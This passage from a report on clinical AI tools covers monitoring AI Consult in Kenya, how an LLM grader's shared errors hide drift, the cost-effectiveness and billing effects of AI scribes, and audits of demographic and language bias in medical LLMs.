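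Officers' notes did change during the earlier study, in which the share of visits in the AI Consult group with an initial red output fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers had learned to avoid errors before the tool flagged them. Officers may also have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. A monitoring team that saw only the falling number of alerts could not distinguish between these explanations or rule out that the model had become less sensitive.

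### Monitoring as a cycle

A health service can organise monitoring as a cycle. The service logs what the tool does, has experts review a sample, tracks how staff respond, and retests the tool after every update. It pauses the tool if the results cross a limit set in advance, and it reports incidents. It then uses the findings to change the tool's instructions, the training or the limits.

The log should record the model's input and output, who saw the output, and which versions of the model and the instructions were running. In the Kenyan trial, a faulty setting in the record system gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult, causing 45 protocol violations before staff corrected it. If the log records who saw each output, a simple daily check can find such a fault.

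In ordinary care, the same kind of fault might show advice to untrained staff, or switch the tool off for officers who rely on it. Those officers might then mistake the absence of a red alert for approval. Penda's green tick reduces this danger because officers can see that the check has run.

Without a record of the model version, nobody can connect a change in results to its cause. Agweyu and colleagues report that their trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. But enrolment began on 22 April, so either the version changed during the trial or the label is wrong. Storing the version number with each output would show which explanation is correct.

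Experts should review a random sample of outputs as well as those that drew complaints. Reviewers found 50 hallucinations in the 2024 encounters. A clinic could prevent several of these by adding a line or two to the model's instructions. The model misread "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

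The choice of reviewers can matter as much as the size of the sample. Soon after Penda launched the first version in 2024, its own quality team checked 100 cases and rated no output as unsafe. Physicians whom Penda later recruited through a public advertisement found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,000. For recommendations that the physicians considered a major safety concern (2.5%), it would be about 8%. The two reviews covered different periods, but the reviewers probably also applied different standards. A clinic that wants to detect drift should therefore keep the same written standard and have reviewers regularly re-rate some old cases to check that they still apply it consistently.

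Counts of how often staff override advice are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. Penda tracked the share of visits that an officer "left in red", meaning the model's last output still carried a red alert. The company also ran the tool silently for officers without access, so it knew how many of their visits would have ended in red. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among officers who could see the alerts, which showed that many were dismissing them. After coaching, their rate fell substantially.

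But once managers reward a low rate, officers can also achieve it by obeying wrong alerts. Experts can check for this by reviewing a sample, if they score officers' responses to good and bad advice separately, as RAIR and RSR do.

Patients' complaints reveal cases that staff have not noticed, but patients who never see the tool cannot complain about it. A patient may say only that she received the wrong tablets, so someone at the clinic has to look up what the model advised at that visit.

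After rerunning its stored cases on an updated model, the clinic can run the new version silently beside the old one for a week or two. Penda built its tool to make swapping models easy, and tools like this need these checks most. Holly Wiberg, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told TechTarget that evaluation should be ongoing rather than a single event.

In a Viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum*, Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard want oversight of generative tools to resemble the training and certification of clinicians, with supervised practice and regular assessments (reported in Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). The comparison supports repeated testing, but it has limits. A developer can replace a model after it has been assessed, whereas a doctor who passes an exam remains the same person. A model's errors can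 also simultaneously affect every clinic that uses it.

### When to pause, and what to report

A clinic that sets a limit on unsafe outputs has to allow for chance. Suppose it reviews 200 red alerts a month and normally finds unsafe advice in 4.2% of them, the rate in the Kenyan trial, or about eight a month. If it investigates whenever it finds 15 or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the true rate doubles, it has about a 71% chance of noticing in the first month.

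Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so crossing this limit should lead to a quick investigation rather than automatically withdrawing the tool. But a very serious event should pause the tool at once, until someone has examined the log.

The trial had stricter rules than most clinics do. An independent board examined the safety data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Investigators had to report every serious adverse event to the board, the sponsor and the ethics committees within 48 hours of learning of it, and follow up with details within five working days.

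The researchers looked for harm by phoning every patient. Penda's routine safety reports during the earlier study included no case of AI Consult's advice actively causing harm, but such reports depend on someone noticing that a patient got worse and suspecting the tool. A clinic that cannot afford to call everyone could call a random sample, plus patients whose officer overrode a red alert. It should also send its incident reports to the tool's provider, which can warn other clinics that use the same version.

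### Models that grade other models

Penda's software made more than 8,000 model calls a day during the earlier study, far more than its physicians could review. Simple automatic measurements can cover all of them. A sudden change in response times, in the number of blank outputs or in the share of red alerts at one clinic is a reason to investigate. Penda found by watching clinicians at work that the tool had become too slow for its advice to arrive in time, and such measurements might also have revealed this fault.

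These counts do not show whether the advice is correct. To check that, a hospital can have a second LLM grade each output. The earlier study offers a rare comparison of LLM grading with human review. The tool reduced treatment errors by 13% and diagnostic errors by 16% according to physicians' ratings, and by 22% and 19% according to grades from GPT-4.1, also made by OpenAI.

GPT-4.1 may have graded more consistently than the physicians. If physicians mark some errors almost at random in both groups, the difference between the groups shrinks. But GPT-4.1 may also have favoured notes that officers had edited to address feedback from GPT-4o, a closely related model. Korom and colleagues' comparison cannot separate these explanations. Grades from another company's model would help, as would examining the visits where GPT-4.1 and the physicians disagreed.

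As with the warning lights in the Lahore trial, a grader cannot detect errors that it shares with the model it grades. A grader trained mostly on text about patients near sea level might also classify the blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal and pass the false alert. Penda's "left in red" rate is even more exposed to this problem, because the same model gives the advice and judges whether the officer has dealt with it. An officer who rightly ignored the alert would count as having left the visit in red.

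Shared errors also make drift harder to see. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 8% of outputs, and the grader misses half of these errors because it makes the same mistakes. If the grader catches 80% of the rest, the measured error rate is 3.2%. An update that doubled the shared errors would raise the true rate to 12% but leave the measured rate at 3.2%.

Experts can correct for this by checking some of the outputs the grader passed. Suppose the grader flags 500 of 10,000 outputs. Experts check 200 of the flagged outputs and find that 120 are wrong, which suggests about 300 errors among the 500. They also check 200 of the 9,500 passed outputs and find four errors, which suggests about 190 more. Because they found only four, the true number among the passed outputs could be anywhere from about 50 to 480. A hospital can therefore use an LLM grader to find cases for experts to read, but it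 should not treat the grader's count as the tool's error rate.

Fox and colleagues found that LLM graders also tend to miss omissions, so a falling error count may mean only that the tool now leaves more out and makes fewer false statements.

### What hospitals do in practice

Published descriptions of monitoring are scarce. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none that described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, because a hospital may monitor a tool without describing it in a paper. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen or whether any of the systems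 were generative.

Hospitals have little tested advice on how to monitor an AI tool. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, included 39 sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. The review found only one guideline, which gave little detail on which measures or statistical methods to use. The most common measures, such as the share of sick patients a program correctly identifies, suit a program that answers yes or no and are harder to apply to a paragraph of advice that may be right about the diagnosis but wrong about the dose.

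Cost is another obstacle. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen points out that US hospitals mostly evaluate and monitor their own AI, which some cannot afford to do. In their safety study of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and health services will do this work unless regulators require it. Clinics that use the same tool could share some of this cost by pooling their logs and expert reviews. They would also find rare faults sooner, since an error that occurs about once a year at each clinic would appear about once a month across 12 clinics.

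## Monitoring cost-effectiveness

Audits, expert reviews and retests make a tool safer, but the supplier's price does not cover their cost. To find out whether a tool is worth using, a health service has to compare care that uses the tool, including all its oversight, with care that does not.

The result of a cost-effectiveness analysis depends on what the AI tool replaces, such as human scribes or doctors' own typing, and on whose costs are counted. A clinic may count only its own spending, while an insurer counts the bills it pays. An analysis for society as a whole also includes patients' travel and lost wages.

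### Two ways to compare cost with health

Health economists often measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of each additional QALY:

**ICER = (cost with the tool − cost without it) ÷ (health with the tool − health without it)**

A funder compares the ICER with a threshold, the most it will pay for one QALY. The ratio works badly for a tool that hardly changes patients' health, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result, and a small error in that number can multiply the result or reverse its sign. Net monetary benefit avoids the division by converting the health gain into money:

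**Net monetary benefit = threshold × extra health − extra cost**

If the result is positive, the tool is worth its cost at that threshold. The table shows four invented tools, with a threshold of $10,000 per QALY. A gain of 0.0001 QALYs is about 53 minutes of full health.

| Tool | Extra cost per patient | Extra QALYs per patient | ICER | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 0.0001 | $20,000 | −$1.00 |
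| B | $2 | 0.00001 | $200,000 | −$1.90 |
| C | $2 | −0.0001 | −$20,000 | −$3.00 |
| D | −$2 | 0.0001 | −$20,000 | $3.00 |

Tools A and B differ by less than an hour of health per patient, yet B's incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is ten times as high as A's. Tools C and D have the same ICER, although C raises costs and harms patients while D saves money and helps them.

If the health gain is exactly zero, the ICER is undefined and the net monetary benefit is the money the tool saves or loses. If a trial leaves the health gain uncertain, analysts should calculate the net monetary benefit across the range of plausible health effects, including harmful ones.

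### The cost of oversight

Studies that count only the price of the software can leave out several other costs:

- connecting the tool to the patient record, and repairing the connection when either one changes
- training staff, including those who join later
- the time clinicians spend reading, checking and correcting outputs
- audits in which experts review a sample of outputs
- retesting after the supplier updates the model or someone rewrites its instructions
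- extra treatment, compensation and lost health when an error gets through
- the staff, forms and practice that keep the service running during an outage

Some of these costs hardly depend on the number of patients, so they are higher per patient in a small clinic. If physicians audit 200 outputs a month, at ten minutes each and $15 an hour, the audit costs $500 a month. That is 5 cents per patient for a group of clinics with 10,000 patients a month, but 50 cents for a single clinic with 1,000.

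A hospital can also ask whether a check is worth its cost. In the earlier example of a hospital that signs 100,000 scribe notes a year, two extra minutes of checking per note took 3,333 hours and stopped about 1,770 more serious errors. If an hour of a doctor's time costs $100, the hospital pays about $190 for each error stopped. Spending eight minutes per note on the full transcript would take another 10,000 hours. If that raised the share of errors caught from two thirds to 90%, each further error stopped would cost about $800.

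Whether either check is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors would do. If one serious error in 100 injures a patient, the two-minute check costs about $19,000 per injury prevented, and reading the transcript costs about $81,000 per additional injury prevented.

### A worked example from Kenya

In the trial of AI Consult, the model cost four US cents per patient and saved 15 cents on antibiotics, a net saving of 11 cents. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that such tools can save money in daily operation, but they caution that the total cost of ownership may change this conclusion.

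Paying clinicians for extra review could quickly use up the 11-cent saving. At an assumed wage of $5 an hour, 11 cents pays for about 80 seconds of their time. The table shows how much of the saving remains at other wages and review times.

| Hourly wage | 30 seconds of review | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 8.9 cents | 6.8 cents | 2.7 cents | 158 seconds |
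| $5 | 6.8 cents | 2.7 cents | −5.7 cents | 79 seconds |
| $10 | 2.7 cents | −5.7 cents | −22.3 cents | 40 seconds |

Judging by the confidence interval for the medians, consultations with AI Consult in the trial were roughly zero to one minute longer. A full extra minute at $5 an hour would leave less than three cents per patient, which would not pay for the monthly audit described above, even in the larger group of clinics.

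The antibiotic saving is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 4 cents, which would cover only the model, to 25 cents, which would also cover about two and a half minutes of review at $5 an hour. Spending on almost every other type of medicine was similar in the two groups, so chance may explain part of the saving.

A rare harm could also cancel the saving. If one patient in 10,000 needed a $1,000 hospital stay because nobody corrected the tool's advice, the average cost would rise by 10 cents per patient.

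Better health could still justify a tool that costs more than it saves. If officers earn $5 an hour and spend two extra minutes per patient, the tool costs a net 5.7 cents per patient. At the trial's best estimate, five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, each failure avoided would cost about $11. At the most favourable estimate, 13 fewer, it would cost about $4. At the least favourable, one more failure per 1,000, the clinics would spend more money and have more treatment failures.

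Net monetary benefit expresses all these outcomes in dollars. If a funder would pay $20 to avoid one treatment failure, the best estimate is a gain of about 4 cents per patient, with a range from a loss of about 8 cents to a gain of about 20 cents. The Kenyan data therefore do not establish whether AI Consult is cost-effective, even though the model itself is very cheap.

### Time saved by AI scribes

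Randomised trials of AI scribes have found modest savings in the time clinicians spend on notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which researchers assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or usual care from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. Compared with usual care, time in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect per visit may have been larger.

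*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of the Abridge scribe at UW Health in Wisconsin, which bought licences for it in 2024. Sixty-six clinicians started using the scribe in three waves, in random order. With extreme values excluded, time in notes fell by 0.34 hours (0.25 to 0.43), or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day. The reduction in work outside normal hours was not statistically significant after a similar exclusion.

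A larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres that introduced the AI scribes Ambience, DAX or Abridge between June 2023 and August 2025. After adjustment, the 1,809 clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation than the others for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record as a whole. They may have spent some of the saved time checking notes or answering messages. Clinicians at four of the five centres chose whether to have a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

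Reviewing an AI draft can also use up some of the time the draft saves. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a 2026 simulation of primary-care visits, documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But total visit length, including time spent reviewing and editing the note, did not differ significantly.

### Whether the savings cover the licence

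Whether a given scribe is good value depends on the hospital, because licence prices and set-up costs vary. Rotenstein's group estimated that a clinician with a scribe brought in an extra $167 a month (confidence interval $87 to $248), but did not compare this with the cost of the scribe. If a licence cost $250 a month, the extra revenue would cover two thirds of it, and the hospital would have to find the other $83 elsewhere.

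The time saved might cover the difference. If a clinician has 16 eight-hour days of scheduled patient care a month, saving 13.4 minutes a day frees about 3.6 hours, worth about $360 at $100 an hour. But a salaried doctor who goes home earlier does not reduce the hospital's wage bill. If she sees another patient instead, the hospital may earn a fee, but counting both the fee and the time as savings would count the same benefit twice.

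If the hospital pays for each clinician, the cost per note also depends on how often clinicians use the scribe. For a clinician with 80 visits a month, a $250 licence costs about $9 per note if she uses the scribe in a third of visits, as in the Los Angeles trial, and about $4 if she uses it in 71%, the median in Wisconsin. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, only 32% of users in the five-centre study used their scribe in more than half of their visits. A hospital could therefore save money by reassigning rarely used licences.

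The savings are easier to see where AI replaces paid staff. UW Health cut the number of clinicians with a virtual scribe from 250 to 35 as it expanded its use of AI, and Afshar and Baumann report that virtual scribe costs fell by $4.4 million. This figure leaves out the costs of AI licences, oversight of the AI and a fallback for outages, so it is not a net saving.

Reducing burnout could be worth more than the minutes saved. In the Wisconsin trial, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. *Beyond Time Saved* puts the annual cost of physician burnout in the US at $4.6 billion, from staff turnover and reduced working hours. Before a hospital claims a share of that sum on the basis of better survey results, it should show that fewer clinicians resigned or cut their hours. Measuring that takes longer than most scribe trials last.

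### Whether bills rise

US clinicians can charge more for a visit if their notes show that it was more complex. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied about 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, between January 2023 and April 2025. Physicians with one of two unnamed commercial AI scribes billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than those without. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, uses these units to set fees. The increase is worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Insurers did not refuse a larger share of the claims.

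Part of the increase came from extra work, since physicians with a scribe saw 0.80 more patients a week. They also billed slightly more per visit. Holmgren and colleagues cannot tell whether this reflects more services, more accurate coding, or "upcoding", which means billing for more than the care justifies.

The innocent explanation has some support. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders gave AI-drafted notes an average of 6.87 out of ten for how well the final billing diagnoses matched the note, compared with 5.94 for notes that clinicians wrote. However, this test did not cover the level at which the hospital charged for the visit. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) offers another explanation, that hospitals are treating sicker patients while simpler care moves elsewhere. If so, bills would have risen without AI, but this would not explain a difference between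 physicians with and without a scribe in the same hospital.

Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers agreed in private that AI scribes are increasing "coding intensity", meaning more diagnoses or higher charges per visit. But she told Axios in April 2026 that good data did not yet exist for 2025, when scribes became widespread.

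Older data do not answer the question. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a shift towards higher charges between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that adopted scribes. That period began years before most hospitals had an AI scribe, and the company attributes the shift mainly to better documentation. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health has announced a nationwide study of the question.

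### A hospital's revenue and the health system's value

Suppose a hospital pays $3,000 a year for each physician's software licence and earns $3,044 more from that physician, a profit of $44. If the extra money comes entirely from higher charges for the same care, insurers and patients lose $3,044, and the health system as a whole gains nothing from the transfer. The system has still spent $3,000 on the software, so it benefits only if any better health and saved clinician time are worth more than $3,000. If some of the money comes from additional visits, the value of those visits counts too.

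*Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) explains that who pays depends on the type of insurance. When an insurer pays a fee for each service, more detailed notes can support higher fees, which employers and workers eventually pay through their premiums. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed sum per member, which rises with the number and severity of the member's recorded illnesses. More detailed notes then bring the insurer more public money, and the hospital benefits only if its contract gives it a share.

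These gains may not last. In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began paying many claims for complex visits one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the higher level. If insurers and government respond by lowering rates for everyone, a clinic without a scribe could lose income even if its billing never changed. A hospital that justifies a long contract by its first year's extra revenue is therefore taking a risk. Dai and colleagues recommend a contract that returns money to the hospital if insurers cut payments in this way. They also advise comparing any scribe's price with cheap alternatives, such as the one Doximity offers free to US physicians.

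The overall effect of scribes and coding tools on health spending is uncertain, according to GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office. Even less is known about their effect on patients' health. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that the commentary published with the five-centre study raised the question of whether patients would be better off even if clinicians saved more time and saw more people.

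### What an economic evaluation should report

CHEERS-AI, a 2024 checklist, sets out what an economic evaluation of an AI tool should report. It extends CHEERS 2022, a 28-item standard for health interventions of all kinds, which already includes the comparison, the perspective, the period covered and the sources of the costs. CHEERS-AI adds items on features of AI, such as how much autonomy the user has and whether the system's performance may change over time. For a generative tool with a human in the loop, a useful report would include the model version, the minutes of review per output and the cost of retesting.

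Agweyu and colleagues give the model, its settings and its running cost, so a clinic can recalculate the running cost for a newer model. It cannot work out the total cost, because the paper leaves out integration, training and audits. The San Francisco study does not name the scribes or give their price, so another hospital cannot tell whether the result applies to the product it is considering. None of these papers was designed as a full economic evaluation, and none of the scribe studies reports a cost per QALY.

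CHEERS-AI is a reporting standard, so following it does not make the conclusions right. Authors can disclose every assumption and still choose a wage that is too low or a review time that nobody achieves in practice.

### A monitoring schedule

A tool's costs and benefits change after launch, as staff check less, suppliers raise prices and insurers adjust payments. The Wisconsin team compared measures such as time in notes and use of the scribe over rolling two-week periods, because the supplier could change the software without notice. They also tested whether clinicians with the scribe had begun to differ from those without it and, if so, looked for the cause. A hospital that gives everyone the tool at once has no such comparison group, which is a reason to introduce the tool in stages.

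The following schedule is a starting point. No study has tested its intervals or limits.

| What to record | How often | Whose perspective | Result that calls for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool, time in notes, and total time in the record | Every two weeks | Clinicians and hospital | A sudden change: look for an update or a fault. Low use for three months: reassign the licence. |
| Charges for the software, support and outages | Monthly | Hospital | Cost per patient 10% over budget for two months: renegotiate. |
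| Hours spent on review, audits and retesting | Monthly, and after each update | Hospital | Oversight costs more than the tool saves: change the checks or renegotiate. |
| Diagnoses and charge levels per visit, with a sample of signed notes checked against recordings | Every three months | Insurers and taxpayers | Higher bills without more care or sicker patients: correct the claims and change the tool's settings. |
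| Errors that reached patients, treatment failures and patients' own costs | Every three months | Patients and health system | Serious harm: pause the tool at once. |
| Net monetary benefit, with low, middle and high estimates | Yearly, and before renewal | Health system | Negative in the middle estimate: renegotiate or withdraw. |

GAO notes that some AI scribes do not store recordings or transcripts. A hospital that wants to check notes against recordings therefore has to arrange storage before it signs the contract, and obtain patients' consent.

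To choose between renegotiation and withdrawal, the hospital can calculate the highest price at which the tool is still worth using:

**Highest worthwhile price = value of health gained + other savings − cost of oversight**

In the Kenyan example, suppose that the tool has no effect on health and that review is the only oversight cost. The tool saves 15 cents per patient on antibiotics. With one extra minute of review at $5 an hour, the clinics can pay up to 6.7 cents per patient for the model without losing money, so a model that costs four cents is worth using. If the supplier raised its price to eight cents, the clinics should ask for a discount. At $10 an hour, the review alone would cost 16.7 cents, which is more than the antibiotic saving. Even a free model would then lose money, so the clinics would have to find a cheaper way to oversee the tool or withdraw it.

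## Monitoring equity

Net monetary benefit is an average over all patients, so a tool can be worth its price even if it gives one group worse care. A health service has to compare groups of patients to notice this. A tool can widen the gaps between these groups in four ways.

Access is unequal if some patients never benefit from the tool, for example because their clinic cannot afford it. Accuracy is unequal if the tool makes more errors for some patients than for others. A tool can also give different advice about two patients whose cases are medically identical. Oversight is unequal if staff at some clinics are less able to catch a wrong output. The same alert may reach a specialist in one hospital and, as in the Kenyan trial, an officer with a three-year diploma in another. The *Lancet* Viewpoint raises this problem for countries where clinicians are scarce.

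| What may be unequal | What to measure for each group |
|---|---|
| Access | Share of eligible visits in which staff or patients used the tool |
| Accuracy | Serious errors per 100 outputs that experts reviewed |
| Treatment of identical cases | Share of test cases in which the advice changes with the patient's identity, minus the share in which it changes when nothing else does |
| Oversight | Share of wrong outputs that staff corrected, and minutes of review per output |

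Measures of access have to track actual use, because device ownership is a poor guide to it. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (Okwei, 2026) cites a survey of lower-income US communities in which 96% of adults owned a smartphone but only about 30% had used remote health monitoring. It also cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of decision support for surgery reported any equity analysis.

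### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers can give an LLM the same case twice and change only the description of the patient, whereas nobody can observe how a doctor would have treated a particular woman if she had been a man. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* argues that the changed description must have caused any difference in the diagnosis, although the test cannot show why. This argument holds only if the model would have repeated its answer to an unchanged prompt, and many models do not always do so.

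In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest tests of this kind. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

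*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller, earlier version of the study, gives more detail on the size of the effects. It used 500 cases and models that included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, with the commercial models tested in September 2024. It measured how far the average answer for each of 23 groups differed from the answer for a patient with no stated background. Depending on the model, the average difference was 0.7% to 2.3% of the scale for urgency, 0.3% to 1.2% for tests, 1.0% to 2.4% for treatment, and 2.2% to 25.0% for whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

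The early version reports that LGBTQIA+ patients received this recommendation about 32% more often. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives the published result as six to seven times as often. Both figures could be right if the 32% is a difference in percentage points, since a rise from 6% to 38% would be more than sixfold.

One case described a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the description called the patient gay, bisexual or transgender, although two physicians saw no reason for one. These models also recommended one when it called the patient heterosexual, so part of the effect may come from mentioning sexuality at all. Omar and colleagues did not measure how often the models changed their answers when the case stayed the same.

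Experts have to judge whether each change in the answer is justified, because a different answer is not always worse. For example, a doctor may have good reason to admit a homeless patient with pneumonia and send home a similar patient who has a warm bed.

### Results for newer models

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases based on records from a Boston hospital. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name, and each model rated their urgency on a five-level scale. The two ratings differed in 9.9% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Nano, 11.7% with Gemini 3 Flash and 43.8% with Nemotron 3 Super.

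These changes can favour either sex. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man, and Gemini 1.34 times as often. Nemotron made many changes, but they favoured women and men almost equally often. DeepSeek's ratings matched hospital admissions about equally well for women and men, so checking accuracy by sex could have missed its bias.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), by the same two researchers, found almost no effect of patients' race or sex on pain care. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, comparing a white man with seven other combinations of race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 69 would be expected to look significant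 by chance.

The pain study also measured how often models give different answers to the same prompt. When the case stated race and sex, Ministral 3's decision on strong opioids changed in 17% of repeats of an identical prompt and differed in 19% of comparisons between a white man and another patient. Without the 17% as a baseline, an auditor might have reported the 19% as a serious bias.

The choice of names can also mislead an auditor. Gemma 3 rated the pain of other patients 0.13 points higher on average than that of a white man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of a white man called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the test, the model would have seemed biased against white men.

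This reassuring result has limits. The six-case part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. The panel included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is its maker's strongest model.

Differences between models were much larger than differences between patients. Depending on the configuration, the white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Two hospitals with different models could therefore treat similar patients very differently, even if neither model responds to race. If the hospitals serve different communities, this is also an equity issue that an identity test at either hospital would not detect.

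Some demographic effects are detectable but too small to matter much. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude rated women's prognosis better than men's by 0.043 on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex.

Social circumstances may change a model's advice more than race does. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), one model's answer changed in 15.6% of cases when the patient was Hispanic and in 26.4% when the patient had a current or past substance use disorder. Bias also differs by task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested more transfers for uninsured patients but less need for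 pain medication in women. A clinic therefore has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions, on the intended task.

### Spelling and tone

How patients write also reveals something about them. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of patients' messages while trying to keep the medical content the same. They added typing errors or extra spaces to some messages, as someone with limited English or little computer experience might, and made others sound uncertain or dramatic. The messages came from 61 simulated cancer cases and 147 health questions on Reddit. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, all of which are now old.

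Dramatic language shifted the models' advice on whether patients could manage at home in about 13% of cases, uncertain language in 10%, typing errors in 7% and extra spaces in 6%. The changes tended to reduce the care the models recommended. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

The results for typing errors and spaces are more convincing than those for tone. Gourabathina and colleagues used simple rules to insert the errors and spaces, but they had Llama 3 rewrite the messages to change the tone, and it may have altered the medical meaning as well.

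A clinic is unlikely to find bias against patients who spell badly by comparing groups in its records, because the records do not show how patients spell. It can take a sample of real messages, correct the spelling, and run both versions through the tool. If the corrected messages get more cautious advice, the tool puts patients who misspell words at a disadvantage.

### Performance by language

Developers train most models on far more text in English than in Hausa or Zulu. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the non-proprietary models, scored 21.7 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six, which have more text available. The losses were greatest in Swahili and Zulu.

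The models' scores also varied more in Swahili and Zulu than in English. The middle half of the scores spanned 8.5 points in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu. A hospital that chooses a model by its English score therefore learns little about how well it will work in Zulu. Models built for medicine were not reliably more consistent across languages.

Low accuracy can mean dangerous advice. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared English with Hausa, a major West African language. Five models small enough to run on local computers gave harmful answers in 5% of English cases and 38% of Hausa cases. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after reviewers rechecked the labels. Sickle cell disease, which is common in West Africa, was the condition tested on which the models did best in English and worst in Hausa. A frontier model gave no harmful answers in either language. Clinics with poor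 internet connections have the most reason to run a model locally, so they may have to choose among the less safe models.

Model performance also varies among languages from the same continent. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, while models generally did worst in languages with little data, such as Wolof. Sorting texts is easier than answering medical questions, so a good result is weak evidence that a model is safe for patients. A hospital could start with a medical test such as the one in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), which covers Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and add cases from its own clinics.

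Accurately translated advice can still be unsuitable. AuntMinnie's *WHO* describes WHO's example of a health ministry in a poor country that asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease. The model may describe an approach that only a rich country can afford. Local clinicians therefore have to check whether the recommended tests and drugs are available, as well as whether the translation is right.

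### What a single reviewer cannot see

Suppose a tool recommends a scan for 40% of high-income patients with a certain complaint and 30% of equally ill low-income patients. A doctor who reviews a low-income patient's case sees that the tool has not recommended a scan, which is often reasonable, but she can't see what it would have recommended if the patient were richer.

The doctor will not notice the pattern from experience either. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 350 patients in each group, according to the sample-size formula for trials. A doctor who sees three such patients from each group a month would have to keep count for almost ten years to reach that number.

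A hospital can find the pattern by pooling many doctors' cases, but it also has to break the results down by combinations of groups. In this invented example, each of the four combinations has the same number of patients.

| Error rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Interpreter | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| All patients | 6% | 6% | 6% |

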